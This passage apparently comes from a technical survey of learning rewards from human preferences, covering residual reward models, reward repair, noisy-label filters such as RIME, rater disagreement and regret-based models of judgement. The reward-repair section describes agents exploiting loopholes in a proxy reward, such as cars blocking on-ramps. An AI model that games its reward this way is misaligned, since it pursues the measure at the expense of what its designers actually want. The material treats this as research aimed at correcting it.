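Residual reward models also needed fewer labels. When Cao and colleagues cut the number of labels on Meta-World from 5,000 to 500 by asking for five per session, PEBBLE succeeded less than 60% of the time, while residual models with handwritten or GPT-5 priors succeeded at least 85% of the time. Residuals also improved SURF, with 2,000 labels on button-press and 5,000 on sweep-into, and MRN, with 100 on button-press and 1,000 on door-open. The method again beat PEBBLE in a small test in which five volunteers gave labels during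 training on window-open.

The researchers also trained policies in simulation using labels from a script, then ran them on a physical arm. After 600,000 simulator steps of training, the arm pushed a cube to its target in 70% of trials with a residual reward model and in 50% with PEBBLE. On a task that combined picking up and reaching, the success rates were 85% and 0%, respectively.

These comparisons favour the residual models because PEBBLE had no prior. The learned priors also contained information from the benchmark, because Cao and colleagues produced the demonstrations with agents trained on the benchmark reward. A real application would have no such reward. The results show that a good prior can replace many labels, but they are weaker evidence of how much better the residual method itself is at learning from raters.

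### When the prior is poor

Cao and colleagues tested how much the prior mattered by replacing it with zero, with random values and with its own negative. With a prior of zero, the method started more slowly than PEBBLE, which they attribute to the missing pre-training. Random values did little lasting harm.

With the negated prior, SAC alone learned nothing useful on button-press, but the residual model still reached 100% success. A negated prior is still informative because its low values consistently mark good behaviour, and the residual can learn this by using the prior as an input. The reward model's agreement with the script reached nearly 100% within 50,000 steps, though the paper doesn't report whether the model had already trained on the pairs used to measure agreement. On door-unlock, the method also overcame a negated prior, but it learned more slowly than PEBBLE.

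The distances in these priors were mostly below 1, so a residual between −1 and 1 could override them. A misleading prior with much larger values would be harder to correct. The method therefore scales down any prior with a standard deviation above 1.

A sensible-looking prior can also slow learning. GPT-5's reward for walker-walk adds a score for speed to scores for height and posture, so a walker that stands still at the right height gets half the maximum. The benchmark reward multiplies posture and speed instead, and gives the same walker one-sixth of the maximum. If the walker starts moving at a quarter of the target speed, the benchmark reward rises from 0.17 to 0.38, but GPT-5's reward rises by only about 0.01 out of 2. The prior therefore barely rewards the walker's first steps. On the Control Suite tasks, policies learned more slowly with GPT-5's rewards than with a handwritten prior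 that only rewarded staying upright.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Some priors are accurate for most behaviour but contain a loophole. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of rewarding cars for high average speed, which may lead them to block motorway on-ramps. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), learns a correction $g$ for individual transitions:

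$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s')=r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g_t(s,a,s').$$

The proxy reward is the designer's original function, and $t$ counts rounds of feedback. In each round, PBRR trains the policy afresh on the repaired reward, so the reward stays fixed during training. Raters then compare the policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an older controller.

The reference policy is useful even if it performs poorly, because it shows raters behaviour without the loophole. If every car in both clips helps block the on-ramp, comparing the clips provides little information about blocking. Raters can see the problem directly when they compare a blocked ramp with an open one.

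PBRR also changes the loss. Suppose blocking the ramp has a proxy return of 10 and normal traffic has a return of 6, but the rater prefers normal traffic. The correction could add 5 to normal traffic or subtract 5 from blocking. The ordinary loss treats these solutions the same way, because the difference between the returns is the same. PBRR prefers to subtract, on the assumption that most loopholes come from rewards that are too high. Its loss is

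$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L^{+}+\lambda_2\mathcal L^{-}.$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss on the comparisons. $\mathcal L^{+}$ is the average of $g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2$ over pairs that the original proxy orders correctly, where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction for a trajectory. This discourages changes where the proxy agrees with the rater. $\mathcal L^{-}$ covers pairs that the proxy gets wrong, and penalises only the correction to the preferred trajectory. In the traffic example, adding 5 to the total reward for normal traffic adds a penalty of $25\lambda_2$, while subtracting 5 from the total reward for blocking adds none.

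Both extra terms rest on assumptions that can fail. A proxy may order two trajectories correctly even though it gives both too much reward for the same bad step, and $\mathcal L^{+}$ then discourages correcting that error. If the proxy gives good behaviour too little reward, $\mathcal L^{-}$ pushes the correction in the wrong direction. PBRR therefore reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ over successive rounds, so that the comparisons eventually determine the correction.

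Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on a set of benchmarks for reward hacking, in which agents exploit mistakes in the reward. They simulated the labels, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry formula. PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer labels to produce good policies. It succeeded even when the original proxy led to very poor behaviour. An additive correction trained with the ordinary loss, which the researchers treat as equivalent to a residual reward model, did substantially worse.

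Residual models succeed with negated priors because such a prior is wrong almost everywhere, so ordinary comparisons reveal the problem quickly. A loophole can be harder to correct because it may affect only a few transitions, and labels help only if raters see what the agent should have done instead.

The researchers also prove a performance guarantee for a version of PBRR with finitely many states and actions, assuming that the true return is a weighted sum of known features. Up to a constant factor, this version's total loss of return grows no faster over time than that of an earlier method with a similar guarantee. It sometimes compares two other policies when the reference policy would reveal too little.

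### Better rewards or better use of them

Changing how the reward model trains can directly affect how well it agrees with raters. Other methods leave the reward model unchanged and affect only what the policy learns from it.

| Change | Can directly change the reward model's ranking of clips | Changes how the policy uses a given reward |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE's relabelling | No | Yes |
| QPA's hybrid replay | No | Yes |
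| SURF's pseudo-labels and cropping | Yes | No |
| MRN's use of the critic | Yes | No |
| STAR's margin | Yes | No |
| STAR's policy penalty | No | Yes |
| REBEL's agent preference | Yes | No |
| Residual reward models | Yes | No |
| PBRR's corrections | Yes | No |

Changing only the policy can still alter later agreement between the reward model and raters, because a different policy produces different clips for raters to judge. A higher return at the end of a run therefore doesn't show whether the reward model improved. To see which learned reward is more useful, researchers could freeze each final reward model and train a new policy on it with the same algorithm.

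## Mistaken, inconsistent and conflicting labels

When a rater's label contradicts the reward model, the model is usually wrong, but sometimes the label is the problem. The rater may have pressed the wrong key, applied a different standard than an hour earlier, or wanted something that most other raters don't. These causes need different remedies, and most methods for noisy labels deal only with slips such as wrong key presses.

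### Slips, drift and conflict

A slip is a label that the rater would take back on a second look. If a rater slips less than half the time on a pair, asking them about it several times and taking the most common answer will usually correct the mistake.

Drift is a change in the rater's standard during the run. Early on, a rater may prefer a walker that lurches forward and falls to one that stands still, because lurching looks like progress. Later, the same rater may prefer the one that stands, even though both labels were sincere. Drift affects comparisons less than ratings, because a rater who becomes stricter applies the same standard to both clips. However, comparisons do not protect against drift if the rater starts to look for something else, such as posture instead of speed.

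Conflict arises when raters want different things. Collecting more labels shows how many people are on each side but doesn't make them agree.

Repeating some queries helps tell these causes apart. If the same person answers differently a minute later, one of the answers is probably a slip. If their answers are consistent within a session but change between sessions, their standard has probably drifted. If two people each answer consistently but differently, they are in conflict.

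### How fitting every label makes a model worse

Suppose a rater compares ten similar pairs of clips, each with one clip of walking and one of hopping. The rater prefers walking every time but presses the wrong key once. If the reward model can't distinguish the ten pairs, the mistake only narrows the gap between the predicted rewards for walking and hopping, as in the five-item example for Soft-TAC.

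A neural network can usually tell the pairs apart. Once it scores walking 3 units higher in all ten pairs, each correct label has a gradient of 0.047, and the nine together have 0.43. The wrong label has a gradient of 0.95, more than twice as large, so further training mostly fits the mistake. The network can do this by finding a detail of that hop, such as a bent knee, and giving it a high reward. Accuracy on the labels rises from 90% to 100%, while agreement with what the rater wants falls. The policy may then learn to hop with a bent knee.

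### B-Pref's simulated raters

To study imperfect labels, Lee and colleagues defined six simulated raters in B-Pref. One is the oracle, the error-free script that picks the clip with the higher total benchmark reward. Let $y_{\text{oracle}}$ be its label, and let $G_0$ and $G_1$ be the two clips' totals. The "equal" rater calls close pairs a tie:

$$y_{\text{equal}}=\begin{cases}(0.5,0.5)&\text{if }|G_0-G_1|<\delta\\y_{\text{oracle}}&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad\delta=0.1\,\frac{H}{T}\,\bar R.$$

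Here $H$ is the length of a clip, $T$ is the length of an episode, and $\bar R$ is the current policy's average return. If the walker's average return is 600 over 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 30, so the rater labels two clips as tied when their totals differ by less than 3. The threshold rises as the policy improves.

The "mistake" rater reverses the oracle's answer with probability $\epsilon$, which is 0.1 in B-Pref:

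$$y_{\text{mistake}}=\begin{cases}y_{\text{oracle}}&\text{with probability }1-\epsilon\\(1,1)-y_{\text{oracle}}&\text{with probability }\epsilon.\end{cases}$$

The other three are the "skip" rater, which discards a pair if both clips have low totals; the "myopic" rater, which gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one; and the "stochastic" rater, which picks its answers at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula.

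Unlike the stochastic rater, the mistake rater errs as often on obvious pairs as on close ones, which is probably unrealistic.

### What wrong labels cost

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and a PPO version of the 2017 system on two Control Suite and two Meta-World tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, equal and skip raters but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic raters. B-Pref presents these results as charts, but Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, give figures for PEBBLE with a script that made mistakes during online training:

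| Wrong labels | Walker-walk, return | Button-press, success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 877 | 100% |
| 10% | 749 | 93% |
| 30% | 431 | 22% |

The runs with 30% wrong labels had twice as many labels as those with 10%, so the extra mistakes did more harm than the table shows.

Declaring ties or skipping queries did much less harm than making mistakes, and may even have helped. On quadruped-walk, PEBBLE's average return was 620 with the oracle, 743 with the equal rater and 776 with the skip rater. Results varied widely over five runs, but Lee and colleagues also found ties and skipped queries more useful than a full set of perfect choices on this robot.

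Softening every label by the same amount, as STAR does, still leaves wrong labels favouring the wrong clip, and it did little to help in tests. In B-Pref it brought only marginal gains on the walker. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with 30% wrong labels, a similar change left the walker's return at 425, about the same as PEBBLE's 431.

### RIME's test for each label

RIME keeps, discards or reverses each label individually. It assumes that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that still has a large loss is more likely to be wrong.

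Suppose every correct label has a loss of at most $\rho$. The reward model then gives the clip the rater really prefers a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, and the other clip at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. If the rater chooses the other clip by mistake, the loss on that label is at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})\approx-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If $\rho=0.1$, correct labels have losses of at most 0.1 and wrong ones have losses of at least 2.35. At $\rho=\ln 2$, this gap disappears.

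After a feedback session, RIME applies the test in these steps:

1. It takes $\rho$ as the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous update. In the first session it sets $\rho$ to infinity.
2. It computes a threshold $\tau=-\ln\rho+0.5\rho+\beta s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. The weight $\beta$ starts at 3 and falls to 1, because a policy that is changing quickly produces unfamiliar clips, on which correct labels can also have large losses.
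3. It keeps labels with a loss below $\tau$.
4. It reverses labels with a loss above $3\ln 10=6.9$. The model gives the clip chosen in such a label a probability below 0.001.
5. It leaves out the remaining labels and trains the reward model on the rest.

The next table shows how this works for $\rho=0.1$ and $s=0.8$. The first column is the probability the model gives to the clip the rater chose.

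| Probability | Loss | Early, $\beta=3$, $\tau=4.75$ | Later, $\beta=1$, $\tau=3.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | Keep | Keep |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | Keep | Discard |
| 0.0005 | 7.60 | Reverse | Reverse |

Like Soft-TAC, RIME can go wrong when the label is right and the reward model is wrong. RIME can do more harm in this case, because it may reverse the correct label and reinforce the model's error. The bound doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that correct labels already have small losses.

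With error-free labels, however, RIME did no worse than PEBBLE on average. It scored 959 to PEBBLE's 877 on walker-walk, and 678 to 620 on quadruped-walk. At least on these tasks, any harm from discarding or reversing correct labels didn't outweigh the method's benefits.

### The warm start

The test depends on the reward model's predictions, which are poor when there are few labels. PEBBLE also starts with a random reward model after pre-training, and Cheng and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply when the policy began to train on that model's rewards.

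RIME therefore trains the reward model during pre-training to predict the exploration bonus. To set each target, it subtracts the average bonus from the current one, divides by three standard deviations and limits the result to between −1 and 1. A bonus 1.5 standard deviations above average becomes a target of 0.5. When the labels arrive, RIME keeps the policy, the critic and the reward model, so the rewards change less abruptly. The exploration bonus contains no information about what the rater wants, so this warm start can't make the first predictions agree with the rater.

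### RIME's results by error rate

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks at five error rates of up to 30%. Averaged over these error rates, its return was 838 on walker-walk and 416 on quadruped-walk, compared with 692 and 209 for PEBBLE. It also did better on all three Meta-World tasks. On cheetah-run, the two were nearly equal, at 602 and 605.

SURF and MRN did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks. Both methods are designed to learn more from each label, which also gives a wrong label more influence.

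The next table shows how RIME's results changed as the share of wrong labels rose. The label budget stayed the same except in the last column, where it was twice as large.

| Task | Label budget | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, double budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, return | 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped-walk, return | 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button-press, success | 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

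RIME performed fairly well with 20% wrong labels, but needed more labels to do so with 30%. How much the filter and the warm start helped varied by task. On the walker task with 30% wrong labels, PEBBLE scored 431. Adding only the warm start raised this to 483, adding only the filter raised it to 457, and adding both raised it to 741. On button-press, the filter alone raised the success rate from 22% to 65%.

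The same tests included an online trial of mean absolute error as the loss. This is the probability that the model gives to the clip the rater rejected, and it equals Soft-TAC with $\alpha=0.5$ up to a constant factor. With 30% wrong labels, it raised PEBBLE's success on button-press from 22% to 71% and its return on quadruped-walk from 125 to 246, but it made little difference on the walker. Changing only the loss can therefore provide some of the benefit of RIME's filter without a decision on each label.

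Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of Hopper during training. The students knew only that it should do backflips. Nearly 40% of their 100 labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. Using the students' labels, RIME trained Hopper to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Some of the contradictory labels may not have been mistakes, since the students could have had a different idea of a good backflip.

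### Hypothesis-space batch cutting

RIME has to identify which labels are wrong. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, avoid this step by judging reward functions on a whole batch of labels at once. The hypothesis space is the set of reward functions that are still candidates. A candidate gets a vote for each label whose pair it orders as the rater did.

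If the method kept only candidates with a full set of votes, one wrong label would eliminate the rater's true reward function for good. It therefore allows for some wrong labels. With $N$ labels in a batch and an assumed maximum share $\gamma$ of wrong ones, a candidate survives if

$$V(\theta)\geq\lfloor(1-\gamma)N\rfloor,$$

where $V(\theta)$ is its number of votes and the brackets mean rounding down. With ten labels and $\gamma=0.2$, a candidate needs eight votes. The true reward function survives two wrong labels, whichever two they are. With three wrong labels in one batch, it gets only seven votes, and later batches can't bring it back.

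The limit applies to every batch, so knowing the average error rate isn't enough. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about 32% of ten-label batches contain at least three wrong labels. The true reward function would then have about a 98% chance of being ruled out within ten batches. With batches of 100 and $\gamma=0.3$, the chance of exceeding the limit in any one batch is about 0.6%, but the method would learn from new labels less often.

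Raising $\gamma$ also lets more bad candidates through. A reward function that orders pairs at random passes a ten-label batch 0.1% of the time at $\gamma=0$, 5% at $\gamma=0.2$ and 17% at $\gamma=0.3$.

No computer can check every possible neural network, so the software trains 16 networks to satisfy a smooth version of the vote count. It then replaces those that fail the exact test with slightly altered copies of the ones that pass. The reward is the average of the 16 networks' outputs. Raters see a pair only if at least five of the networks disagree with the others about it.

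On their version of walker-walk, Xie and colleagues compared the method with three networks trained on the ordinary cross-entropy loss. A script supplied the labels as new behaviour came in. Both methods scored the following returns, where planning with the benchmark reward itself scored 473:

| Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Batch cutting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 444 | 459 |
| 10% | 421 | 441 |
| 20% | 402 | 447 |
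| 30% | 277 | 417 |

The results are good, but the conditions favoured the method. The researchers set $\gamma$ to the true error rate and reversed randomly chosen labels within each batch, so the number of wrong labels per batch probably never exceeded the limit. In a separate test with 20% wrong labels, $\gamma=0.3$ worked about as well as 0.2, while $\gamma=0$ worked much worse. The method also used 16 networks, while the baseline used three. The robot chose its actions with a planner that simulated possible futures, so the experiments didn't test how well a policy and critic would learn as the rewards changed.

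### Many unreliable raters

With a large group of raters, each person may make different kinds of mistakes. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, deal with this by making it costly for the reward model to distinguish between inputs. An encoder network turns each state and action into a normal distribution over a set of hidden numbers, called the latent space. A decoder draws a sample from this distribution and turns it into a reward. The loss is

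$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\phi\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(z\mid s,a)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\right)\right],$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed standard normal.

The second term is zero only if the encoder gives every input the same standard distribution, in which case the rewards contain no information about behaviour. With one hidden number, moving the mean by $m$ adds $m^2/2$ to the distance. At $\phi=100$, the value in the experiments, a shift of 0.1 on every input adds 0.5 to the loss, compared with 0.693 for a pure guess on a pair. A pattern that many labels support can reduce the loss on those labels by more than this penalty, but a detail that fits one wrong label usually can't.

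The method trains several such models and averages their rewards, giving more weight to models whose distributions are further from the standard one. If the distances for three models are 1, 1 and 2, their weights are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. Xue and colleagues treat this distance as a measure of confidence, but a model that has memorised a mistake can also be far from the standard distribution, and it would then get extra weight.

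The experiments used PEBBLE and 100 simulated raters who labelled clips during training. The raters differed in how randomly they chose, how heavily they weighted the end of a clip, how often they reversed an answer (up to 20% of the time), and when they called a tie. On walker-walk, PEBBLE's return with these raters was about half its return with an error-free script, and the new method recovered nearly all of the loss. On cheetah-run, return was about 200 with $\phi = 1$, about 400 with $\phi = 10$, and nearly 600 with $\phi = 100$.

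The stronger penalty also narrowed the range of predicted rewards on cheetah-run, which the researchers see as one reason for the improvement. A narrower range doesn't by itself make the model rank clips more accurately, and they report no pairwise accuracy, so the gain could come from better agreement, steadier policy training or both.

All 100 raters based their labels on the same benchmark reward. They made different mistakes but had the same goal, so one reward function could in principle satisfy them all. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about raters with conflicting preferences.

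### Comparing scores within short windows

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) addresses drift in how people score an agent continuously. It used existing data from 50 people who had watched agents play three visual games: Bowling, Find Treasure, and Hide and Seek. Each person gave scores between −1 and 1 in real time for five or ten minutes. The agents then continued training without human scoring, using a reward model learned from the earlier scores.

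The researchers found nearly identical clips, at least 100 steps apart, that the same person had scored very differently. They interpret this as a change in the person's standard, but lapses of attention could produce the same pattern.

Pref-GUIDE turns the scores into comparisons, but only between clips from the same window of ten, which covers about five seconds. Suppose a person gives a wandering agent 0.2 and an idle one −0.1 early in the session, then −0.3 and −0.6 later. A model trained to reproduce the scores has to predict both 0.2 and −0.3 for wandering. But wandering scores higher than idling within each window, so the comparisons are consistent. A pair counts as a tie if its two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range.

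Ten scores produce 45 comparisons, but these contain no more information than the scores themselves, and a single careless score affects nine of the comparisons. Early and late behaviour are also never compared directly within a window, so the reward model has to connect the two through states that appear in both.

For the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, agents trained on these comparisons did better in all three games than agents trained on a model of the raw scores. For all 50 people, the agents trained on comparisons did slightly worse in Find Treasure. Removing either the windows or the ties reduced performance.

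### Combining raters by vote

A second version of Pref-GUIDE combines feedback from the 50 people. It trains one reward model per person, and every model votes on pairs of clips from the whole group. The average vote on each pair, after normalising, becomes a soft label for training a new reward model. If 35 of the 50 models preferred clip A, the average vote would be 0.7.

This version did about as well with all 50 people as with the best 15. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, its agents outperformed agents trained on an expert-written dense reward. Training one model on everyone's comparisons worked better in Bowling but worse in the other two games. Replacing the soft labels with a simple majority vote was worse in all three.

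Voting between models has an advantage over pooling the data because each person's model predicts a preference for every pair, including those the person never saw. But each model extrapolates from a few minutes of scores, so some of its votes may not match what that person would have chosen.

### Lowering rewards where annotations vary

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* (2026) instead lowers rewards where annotations vary, which steers the policy towards behaviour that raters judge consistently.

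For example, suppose ten people score behaviours, and the reward is their average score minus half the standard deviation. Nine people give a fast hop 1 and one gives it −1, so the average is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.6 and the reward is 0.5. If all ten give a slow walk 0.6, its reward stays at 0.6, so one person's strong objection to the hop is enough to make the policy learn to walk instead.

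The discount doesn't always help the person in the minority, though. If nine people give a behaviour 0 and one gives it 1, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the reward is −0.05, which is lower than if all ten had given it 0. Labelling mistakes also increase the variation, so the policy may avoid good behaviour because it is hard to judge.

### The rater in the minority

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer a fast hop and 30 prefer a slow walk. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives the hop a 0.7 probability of being preferred, which describes the group correctly. But if these are the only options, a policy that maximises reward learns to hop every time, not 70% of the time.

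An overall agreement score can hide this. Suppose the raters split this way on half of all pairs and agree on the rest, and the reward model always predicts the majority's choice.

| Labels from | Pairwise accuracy | TAC |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 85% | 0.7 |
| The 70 in the majority | 100% | 1.0 |
| The 30 in the minority | 50% | 0.0 |

The model agrees well with the group, but its ranking is no better than chance for 30 people. If researchers replaced the labels with majority decisions before measuring accuracy, the model would score 100% and the results would no longer show the conflict.

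Methods that resist mistakes can make this worse, because a sincere label from a small minority can look like a mistake. If 2% of raters sincerely prefer the walk, a model that matches the group gives their choice a probability of 0.02, which means a loss of 3.9. RIME may discard labels with a loss that high. Without them, the model can become more confident in the majority's choice, until RIME switches the minority's new labels to that choice. Soft-TAC's theorem on wrong labels doesn't distinguish mistakes from sincere disagreement either, and guarantees the majority's order on each pair in both cases.

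Majority preferences may not form a consistent order. Suppose three raters rank three gaits, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majorities, so some disagreement between the model and the raters would remain even with perfect labels and unlimited training.

Ji and Chen checked whether some groups had more influence on the vote than others. The 15 people with the lowest cognitive test scores made up 30% of participants and cast between 29% and 30% of the winning votes in each game, so the vote didn't systematically exclude them. Ji and Chen didn't group people by how they wanted the agent to play, so it's unclear whether those who wanted it to play differently kept losing.

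If researchers record who gave each label, they can report accuracy for each rater, with the lowest score next to the average. They can also repeat some queries to see whether a rater with a low score is careless or consistently wants something else. If the rater is consistent, better filtering of labels won't help, and someone has to decide whether to train separate policies, look for behaviour that everyone accepts, or follow the majority.

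## How human judgement differs from the benchmark reward

A rater who makes no mistakes can still rank clips differently from the benchmark reward. A reward model that reproduces all of that rater's answers will disagree with the benchmark as often as the rater does, and a policy trained on it may earn a low benchmark return. Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but more labels won't fix this disagreement because they only bring the model closer to the rater.

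The rater may want something the benchmark reward leaves out, such as a smooth gait when the benchmark mainly rewards speed. Benchmark return then measures success at a different task from the one the rater had in mind. This mismatch doesn't always lower the score. In the 2017 experiments, the four-legged Ant scored higher when trained on human labels than on simulated ones.

A rater may want exactly the behaviour that the benchmark rewards, but judge a clip by what it is likely to lead to as well as by the reward earned during it. The reward model can then disagree with the benchmark about many short clips and still train a good policy.

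### Partial return and regret

The standard formula assumes that a rater adds up the reward within each clip and usually picks the clip with the higher total, called its partial return. If $r$ is the rater's own reward function, then

$$P_{\text{sum}}[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}},\qquad G_i=\sum_t r(s^i_t,a^i_t).$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest expected return after taking action $a$ there. Then

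$$\rho(\sigma)=\sum_t\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad P_{\text{regret}}[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\rho(\sigma^2)-\rho(\sigma^1))}},$$

where $\rho(\sigma)$ is the regret of clip $\sigma$. A clip that contains only best actions has zero regret, and every worse action adds to it. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discount, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel, which leaves

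$$\rho(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\left[G+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right].$$

Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of -1 for each move, +1 for each coin it picks up, and +50 for the move that reaches its destination. It starts five moves from the destination. In clip A it drives three cells in the wrong direction and picks up three coins. In clip B it drives three cells towards the destination and finds no coins.

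| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −3 |
| Best return available at the start | 46 | 46 |
| Best return available at the end | 43 | 49 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

Given the same reward function, a rater who judges clips by partial return picks clip A with probability 0.953, while a rater who judges them by regret picks clip B with the same probability.

Short clips make such conflicts more likely because they cut off the consequences. Knox and colleagues describe one car that is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape lowers the reward, so the car heading for the wall has the higher partial return, although most people would probably prefer the clip of the scraped car.

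### What a standard reward model learns from regret

Regret is a sum over steps, so a standard reward model can fit a rater who judges by regret if it predicts $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$ at each step instead of the reward. In the van example, the model would predict −1 for each move in clip A and 0 for each move in clip B.

These predictions disagree with the true reward about the two clips, but both functions favour driving straight to the destination. In deterministic tasks, the prediction is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. Low agreement with the benchmark on short clips therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a low return.

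The undetermined offset can still cause problems in tasks that end on success. If the model adds 2 to every prediction, a van can collect unlimited reward by driving back and forth forever, so the policy learns never to arrive.

### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues also compared the two accounts in theory by asking whether each is identifiable. They imagined a rater who follows one account and labels every possible pair of clips infinitely often. The account is identifiable if every reward function that best fits those labels has the same optimal policies as the rater's own reward function.

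Regret is provably identifiable, with or without random variation in the rater's answers. Regret can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only in clips where every action is the best available. Those clips rank highest for the rater, and together they show which actions are best in each state. A reward function that reproduces the rater's ordering ranks the same clips highest, so it has the same best policies.

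If a rater always prefers the segment of behaviour with the higher partial return (the sum of its rewards), the labels give only the order of outcomes, which isn't enough to tell whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The labels are the same whether the win is worth 11, which makes the risk worthwhile, or 9, which doesn't.

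A rater who judges clips by regret would answer differently in the two cases. When a win is worth 11, this rater prefers the risky action even in clips where it loses, because taking it was the right decision.

Partial return can also fail in deterministic environments. Suppose one route to a goal takes a single step with a reward of -10, and another takes two steps with a reward of -4 each. The longer route is better, with a total of -8. If its steps had rewards of -6 each, its total would be -12 and the shorter route would be better. In both cases, a rater comparing one-step clips by partial return prefers each step of the longer route to the single step of the shorter one, so the labels can't be used to tell which route is better.

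When clips are one step long, labels based on partial return also contain no information about the discount factor, which can change the best policy. Labels based on regret do contain this information, because regret depends on later rewards even in a one-step clip.

These results describe ideal raters. The theorem assumes that the rater can recognise the best action everywhere, which someone watching a robot attempt a backflip for the first time probably cannot do.

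### Which account fits people better

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10×10 grid to find out how real people judge behaviour. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. People recruited online learned these values as sums of money and practised driving before they compared clips.

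The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 comparisons by 50 people. Because everyone had learned the same reward function, the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip exactly.

Each account used the true rewards, with only their scale fitted. On held-out comparisons, the cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the answer a person gave. Regret therefore fits better, but neither account predicts individual answers well.

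Pairs with the same difference in partial return provide more direct evidence. Among these, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Partial return alone can't explain this pattern.

Regret, the better account of human judgement, also produced better policies from few labels. When the researchers split the data into sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, regret led to nearly optimal driving more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more comparisons per set, both always did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to help partial return, which did worse than random driving without them.

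Regret is easy to compute in a grid because a computer can work out the best return from every cell. Learning from regret requires $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the reward function being learned, and these change at every update. Knox and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, and approximated $V^*$ and $Q^*$ by working out in advance what a set of policies would encounter. This approximation is much harder for a simulated robot with continuous movements. As an alternative, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point to contrastive preference learning, which uses the regret account to train a policy directly, without a reward model.

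### Training raters and rewording the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the formula and tried to guide people's answers to fit it. They used similar delivery games and again taught everyone the reward function first. They then compared each group that received guidance with a control group that did not.

The simplest intervention displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. Calculating either quantity requires the true reward function, so this experiment only tests whether people can be influenced at all. In other experiments, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it, then labelled clips from either the same game or a new spaceship game.

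The simplest intervention changed only the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage preferences based on partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage preferences based on regret.

The researchers also tried rewording the question in a game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. When outcomes are uncertain, regret measures only the quality of the decision. Another account, change in expected return, also includes luck. It is the clip's reward plus the value of the final state, minus the value of the starting state. To encourage judgements based on change in expected return, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

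The table shows whether people's answers moved towards the intended account, and whether a reward function learned under that account trained better policies than one learned from the control group's answers.

| Intervention | Intended account | People (guided, control) | Answers moved as intended | Better policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
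| Quantity on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
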